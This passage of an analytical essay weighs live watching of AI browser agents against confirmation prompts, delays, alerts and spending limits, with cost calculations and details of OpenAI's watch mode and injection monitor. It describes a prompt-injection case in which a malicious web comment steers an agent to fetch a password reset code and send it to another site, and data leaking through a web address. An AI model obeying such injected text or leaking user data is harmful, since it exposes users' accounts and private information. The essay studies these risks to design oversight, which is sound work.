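| Purchase | Live watching | A wrong date that stays in the form for a minute | A date nobody reads, or a script that pays at once | 10 minutes for the whole errand |
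| Purchase | Confirmation | A wrong date shown in the prompt | A date the prompt leaves out | 15 seconds |
| Purchase | Delay | An error found before the order becomes final | Everything, if the railway charges at once | A review before the deadline |
| Purchase | Rollback or compensation | Part of the loss, if the railway makes an exception | Most of the loss on a non-refundable fare | 15 minutes to write the request |
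| Message | Live watching | A wrong name that stays visible for more than about 10 seconds | A draft sent after 8 seconds | Included in the 10 minutes |
| Message | Confirmation | A wrong recipient, if the prompt shows the full address | The wrong Anna, if it shows only "Anna" | 15 seconds |
| Message | Delay | An error found while the mail program holds the message | An error found later | 2 minutes, before the hold ends |
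| Message | Rollback or compensation | Some confusion, through a retraction or correction | Whatever the recipient has read or done | A minute or so |
| Deletion | Live watching | A wrong file selected on the screen | A background call | Included in the 10 minutes |
| Deletion | Confirmation | A wrong file, if the prompt shows the travel date inside it | A deletion buried in a longer script | 15 seconds |
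| Deletion | Delay | A wrong file found in a folder of files awaiting deletion | A script that bypasses the folder | A minute, at any time before the folder is emptied |
| Deletion | Rollback or compensation | The loss of a file that has a surviving copy | A file without one | A minute, or a request to an administrator |

The railway may offer no way to delay or undo the ticket purchase, so the practical choice is between watching the agent live and having it prompt the person before it buys. The deletion is easier to handle because the files can wait in a folder until the person has time to review them.

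### The ticket with a prompt

Assume that 95% of wrong purchases trigger a prompt, that the person refuses 70% of those, and that a prompt takes 15 seconds to read. The prompt then stops 0.95 × 0.70 = 66.5% of wrong purchases. With the same 2% chance of a wrong date and the same 120-euro ticket,

V = 0.02 × 0.95 × 0.70 × 120 − 0.125 = 1.47 euros

Watching the same purchase lost 3.80 euros.

The 95% may be too low for a payment. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), which covers the product that absorbed Operator, reports that the agent asked for confirmation in 100.0% of its tests on completing financial transactions. The 70% is a guess, and it is higher than the watcher's 50% because a confirmation prompt can show the requested date next to the date in the order.

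Changing the assumptions gives the following net values in euros:

| What changes | Watching | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −3.80 | 1.47 |
| Watching costs nothing, because the person would have sat idle anyway | 1.20 | 1.47 |
| Watching costs nothing and stops 90% of errors | 2.16 | 1.47 |
| The agent asks 44 times during the run | −3.80 | −3.90 |
| The payment is 20,000 euros | 195 | 266 |
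| The payment is 20,000 euros and the agent never asks | 195 | 0 |

The prompt remains the better choice at a higher price, because it stops more of the errors and so gains more from every additional euro at stake. It also remains better if the attention spent watching is ignored, unless the watcher is very good. A middling watcher would stop more errors than the prompt only if fewer than about 71% of wrong purchases triggered a prompt (0.50 / 0.70). Even then, the loss would have to be large enough to justify the extra attention.

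Prompt fatigue would have a similar effect. If the person refuses only 30% of wrong purchases, the prompt stops 28.5% of them, and watching is better for losses above about 1,130 euros.

A person can also watch live with the prompt in place. The prompt lets 33.5% of wrong purchases through, and a watcher who stops half of those saves another 0.02 × 0.335 × 0.5 × 120 = about 0.40 euros, for 5 euros of attention. With the prompt, watching breaks even when a wrong purchase would lose about 1,490 euros, compared with 500 euros without it.

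Even that is generous, because someone who approves a ticket for Wednesday has probably also overlooked the date on the screen. If watching catches only half of the errors that never triggered a prompt, it breaks even at 10,000 euros. Live watching is therefore worth the time mostly for catching mistakes that the other safeguards don't detect.

### Harmless steps that add up

An agent can do harm through steps that would each pass a check. OpenAI gives an example of prompt injection, an attack in which text on a web page or in an email misleads an AI model into following somebody else's instructions. A user asks an agent to find a restaurant for a group dinner, using their calendar and recent emails. While researching, the agent reads a malicious comment containing instructions to fetch a password reset code from Gmail and send it to another website. Reading comments, opening emails and visiting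 websites are all normal parts of finding a restaurant.

A watcher has a fair chance here, because the search for a reset code has nothing to do with dinner and comes before the harm. If the agent still has to open the email, open the other site and type the code, and each step takes five seconds, the watcher has about 15 seconds, more than the 10 they needed for the misaddressed message. But if the agent reads the mailbox through a connected app instead of the browser, the watcher may see no sign of trouble until the code appears in the form.

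Software can look for the same sign without a person's lapses in attention. For Operator, OpenAI built a monitor that pauses the agent when the screen appears to contain a prompt injection. It caught 76 of 77 attempts (99%) and wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 ordinary screens, or about one in 300. At that rate, roughly one in five runs of 60 screens would have a false alarm. The attempts came from OpenAI's own testing, though, and the monitor had caught only 79% until OpenAI updated it after one session turned up new attacks. It would therefore probably catch less than 99% of attacks that nobody has seen before.

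Small losses can also add up without an attacker. Suppose an agent may spend up to 20 euros per order without asking and, because of a misunderstanding, places 40 orders of 15 euros each. No order triggers a prompt, and together they cost 600 euros. A watcher might become suspicious at the third order, but a spending limit for the whole errand would catch the problem at a chosen amount with nobody watching.

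### Disclosure while browsing

Disclosure is harder to watch for. OpenAI has ChatGPT ask the user immediately before it sends sensitive information, even if the user has already approved the website or task. This works if the model recognises that it is about to disclose something. If it doesn't, the watcher's last chance to step in may be before the agent types the passport number or home address.

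A web address can disclose data too. If an agent opens an address that ends in "?code=48213", the site's owner receives the code when the browser requests the page, before a watcher can read the address on the screen. OpenAI treats this kind of leak as a continuing security engineering problem, which seems right, since a program can inspect an address before the browser opens it, while a person watching the browser sees it too late.

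According to the system card, ChatGPT agent resisted 78% of attempts to extract data already in the conversation and 67% of attempts that required it to fetch the data first. The tests used scenarios that testers had devised, and measured the model alone, without the monitors and other protections around it. The agent did worse when it had to fetch the data, but a watcher would probably do better, because fetching takes several visible steps, while data already in the conversation can leave in one.

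OpenAI tested the agent by hand on eight tasks with a high risk of accidentally disclosing sensitive data, and it passed all eight. This is reassuring but limited evidence, because an agent that failed 30% of such tasks would still pass eight in a row about 6% of the time.

### A button called "Continue"

Suppose the railway has saved the traveller's card, and its website places the order when the agent clicks "Continue". The agent doesn't ask for confirmation because nothing on the page looks like a payment.

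A person who has never used the site reads "Continue" the same way the agent does, even if the button is on the screen for a whole minute. Watching helps only if the person knows something about the site that the agent doesn't, and then one sentence in the original request ("on this site, Continue places the order") would help just as much.

When a site is new to both the person and the agent, it is safer not to save a card on it. The site then has to ask for payment details, and the agent has to go back to the person for them. A developer could also require approval for every form the agent submits on a new site. The person would then have to approve harmless searches too, but only until somebody has learned how the site works.

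### The first run of a costly task

A watcher's time is better spent on the first run of a repeated task, because what the person learns applies to every later run. Suppose an agent will order office supplies once a week, with a 10% chance that it has misunderstood the order form and will make the same mistake every time. Each wrong order costs 40 euros to fix, and the monthly statement reveals the problem after four orders.

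Watching the first run can save all four orders, or 160 euros. If the watcher notices the mistake half the time, the expected benefit is 0.10 × 0.5 × 160 = 8 euros, for 5 euros of attention. If nothing seems wrong, the chance of a hidden misunderstanding falls to about 5.3%, and only three orders are still at stake. Watching the second run is then worth about 3.16 euros, less than the 5 euros it costs.

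Reading the trace before the second run is better still. This can't save the first order, but it can save the other three, so the benefit is 0.10 × 0.5 × 120 = 6 euros. If reading takes three minutes, it costs 1.50 euros, for a net value of 4.50 euros, compared with 3 euros for watching live.

Watching live is better when the first mistake alone would be very expensive. For the 20,000-euro transfer, a watcher who stops half of what the prompt lets through adds a benefit of about 67 euros for attention worth 5 euros. The account number has to stay on the screen long enough for the watcher to compare it with the invoice, and it would not if a script filled in and submitted the form. OpenAI mostly avoided this case by training its agents to refuse such transfers. In its tests, Operator refused 94% of high-risk tasks such as banking transactions, and ChatGPT agent refused 89% of high-stakes financial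 tasks.

### How watch mode worked

OpenAI did once require users to watch. Watch mode appeared in three products, with slightly different rules:

| Product | Where it applied | What paused the agent | What became of the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Certain sites, such as email and financial services | The user became inactive or left the page | Absorbed into ChatGPT agent |
| ChatGPT agent | Sensitive contexts, such as a logged-in email or bank account, and the rest of the run | The user became inactive or left the conversation | Withdrawn |
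| ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser | Sensitive sites, such as financial institutions | The user moved away from the tab | Due to stop working on 9 August 2026 |

OpenAI had users watch Operator on certain websites because mistakes there may have a higher impact. It gave the example of an email service, where the agent might inadvertently share sensitive information. This concern is more about disclosure than about irreversible actions in general. Buying a non-refundable ticket on an ordinary railway website required a confirmation, but nothing in OpenAI's description suggests that the user also had to watch the purchase.

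The rule for ChatGPT agent fits this reading. Once the agent entered a sensitive context, watch mode stayed on until the end of the run, even if the agent moved on to public websites. This makes sense if the danger is that the agent carries private information away, but it is also expensive. If the agent had looked at the user's email at minute 2 of the 40-minute hotel search, the user would have had to stay for the remaining 38 minutes, which would have cost 19 euros at 30 euros an hour.

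Unlike an ordinary live view, watch mode stopped the agent when the user left. But the product could check only whether the user was present, and a person with the right tab open may be reading their phone. Watch mode also didn't slow the agent down while the user was there, so it gave them no extra time to read a draft that was visible for 8 seconds.

The trigger for watch mode may also have been unreliable. In *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, Willison (2025), a software developer, describes trying the feature on GitHub and an online banking site. Neither site seemed to trigger it, and Atlas kept navigating after he switched to another application. He tested only two sites, informally, in the days after launch, so the test can't show how often watch mode failed. He compares watch mode to a driver-assistance system that requires hands on the wheel,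 and he wanted to see it work before counting it as a meaningful protection.

### Why OpenAI used watch mode alongside confirmations

All three products also asked for confirmation before consequential actions. Having both safeguards could be an admission that confirmation wasn't enough, or just ordinary layering. OpenAI describes its approach as layered, with each protection reducing the risk further, and a company that works this way will add layers even when the first is adequate.

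The risk table in the system card for ChatGPT agent has an entry for cases where the agent makes a mistake or "fails to get user confirmation when it should". The entry lists two protections, confirmations and watch mode. Confirmations can't help when the agent fails to ask for one, so watch mode was evidently meant to catch some actions that should have produced a prompt and didn't.

In OpenAI's tests, the agent left little for a live watcher to catch among the most important actions. It asked before 100.0% of permission changes, 99.9% of high-stakes communications and 100.0% of financial transactions. It asked before 91.0% of all relevant actions, a figure OpenAI considers an underestimate because of flaws in the test. The remaining 9% would therefore be mostly less obvious actions, which a watcher may also find harder to recognise.

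OpenAI also lists watch mode as a protection against users who request something harmful. A user who wants the harm won't press stop, but having to stay at the screen may discourage them from running many such tasks unattended, though OpenAI doesn't explain its reasoning.

There seems to be no published measurement of what watch mode achieved. OpenAI gives figures for Operator's other protections (confirmations, refusals and the monitor for prompt injections) but none for watch mode. It comes closest when discussing 31 prompt-injection scenarios. After training, the model was still susceptible to 23% of them, and OpenAI judged only one of these truly concerning. The monitor caught that one, and OpenAI adds that watch mode also covers it. A user would therefore have had to be present, but this doesn't show that the user would have noticed the attack. Tang and colleagues' experiment doesn't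 fill this gap, because their participants could pause the recordings.

A proper test would plant mistakes in identical runs, give one group only confirmations and another group confirmations plus watch mode, and count the mistakes that got through. It would also need to record how long people spent watching, because a small improvement might not be worth 19 euros a run.

Watch mode has largely disappeared along with the products that offered it. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* announces that Atlas is ending and that its functions are moving into ChatGPT and Codex. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* still lists watch mode in ChatGPT agent as a user control, although that agent is no longer available.

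OpenAI makes nearly the opposite promise for the current replacement, the cloud browser in ChatGPT Work. The browser works on signed-in sites, even while the user is away, and its current help page doesn't mention watch mode. In an earlier version of that page, OpenAI told users to keep to public websites that didn't require a sign-in or payment.

OpenAI now lets users leave an agent alone on email sites, so it probably no longer thinks live supervision is essential there. It hasn't said that watch mode failed. It said in 2025 that it might revisit the rule as its other protections improved, and it withdrew whole products rather than this one feature.

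Users can still watch an agent live if they choose to. OpenAI's desktop app includes a browser in which the user can follow and annotate the page, and Anthropic has a browser that opens in a side panel next to the task.

### Calling the person to the live view

A person can also be available without watching. They do something else until an alert tells them to open the live view, and the agent stays paused until they answer. On the train errand, the alert might come when the order form is complete. The person opens the browser on their phone, sees Wednesday in the date field, changes it to Tuesday and hands control back.

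The agent waits, as it does for a confirmation, but the person sees the order page instead of a summary that might leave out the date. They can also go back a page, open the fare conditions or check which Anna the address belongs to. The designer of an ordinary prompt has to anticipate everything the person might want to check.

Using the extra context takes a little more attention. Suppose opening the live view and looking around takes 45 seconds instead of 15, and raises the share of wrong tickets the person refuses from 70% to 85%. For the ticket, the net value rises only from 1.47 to 1.56 euros, and the alert becomes the worse option if the context adds less than 11 percentage points. For the 20,000-euro transfer, the same improvement is worth 57 euros, and the extra time costs 25 cents.

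This may not lead people to refuse more wrong orders, since a tidy order page could also make a wrong order look reasonable. The alert should therefore show what to check ("Compare the date with your request: Tuesday") and open the page where the date appears.

In Microsoft's preview of Copilot Studio, the review email links to the agent's activity map. There the reviewer can open a side panel that lists the agent's activities and marks the one waiting for an answer, which the reviewer can give in the panel. The panel is closer to a trace than to a live screen, but it gives the reviewer some of the context a live screen would. If an administrator switches the panel off, the reviewer has to decide from the email.

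With OpenAI's cloud browser, the confirmation request arrives in the chat, and the user can separately ask for a link that gives them control of the browser. Someone who is unsure about a payment could ask for the link before answering.

Other signals can trigger an alert even if the agent doesn't recognise a commit point. OpenAI's monitor for prompt injections paused Operator because of what was on the screen. Documentation for OpenAI's computer-use interface for developers describes a check that raises a warning when the agent reaches a sensitive site, provided the developer's program supplies the web address. An alert could also call the person in when the agent opens a new website, reaches a set spending total or departs from the approved plan. In the restaurant search, an alert when the agent opened an unfamiliar site after reading the user's email would bring the user to the right page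 before the agent typed the code.

Too many triggers would bring back the fatigue that makes prompts unreliable, and too few would leave the same gaps. Alerts also can't prevent a leak that happens as soon as the agent opens an address, unless a program checks the address first.

The live view also has to work when the person opens it. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* describes a trial in which the browser sometimes asked the reviewer to take over, but the interface was frozen or the login panel didn't appear. The feature didn't work at all in Safari on his Mac, though it worked better on an iPhone. The trial took place the day after the feature was introduced, and the failures involved signing in rather than stopping a mistake. If an agent stays paused through such a failure, the traveller loses some time and perhaps the fare. If it stops waiting and pays,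 the traveller can't use the frozen view to stop it from buying the wrong ticket.
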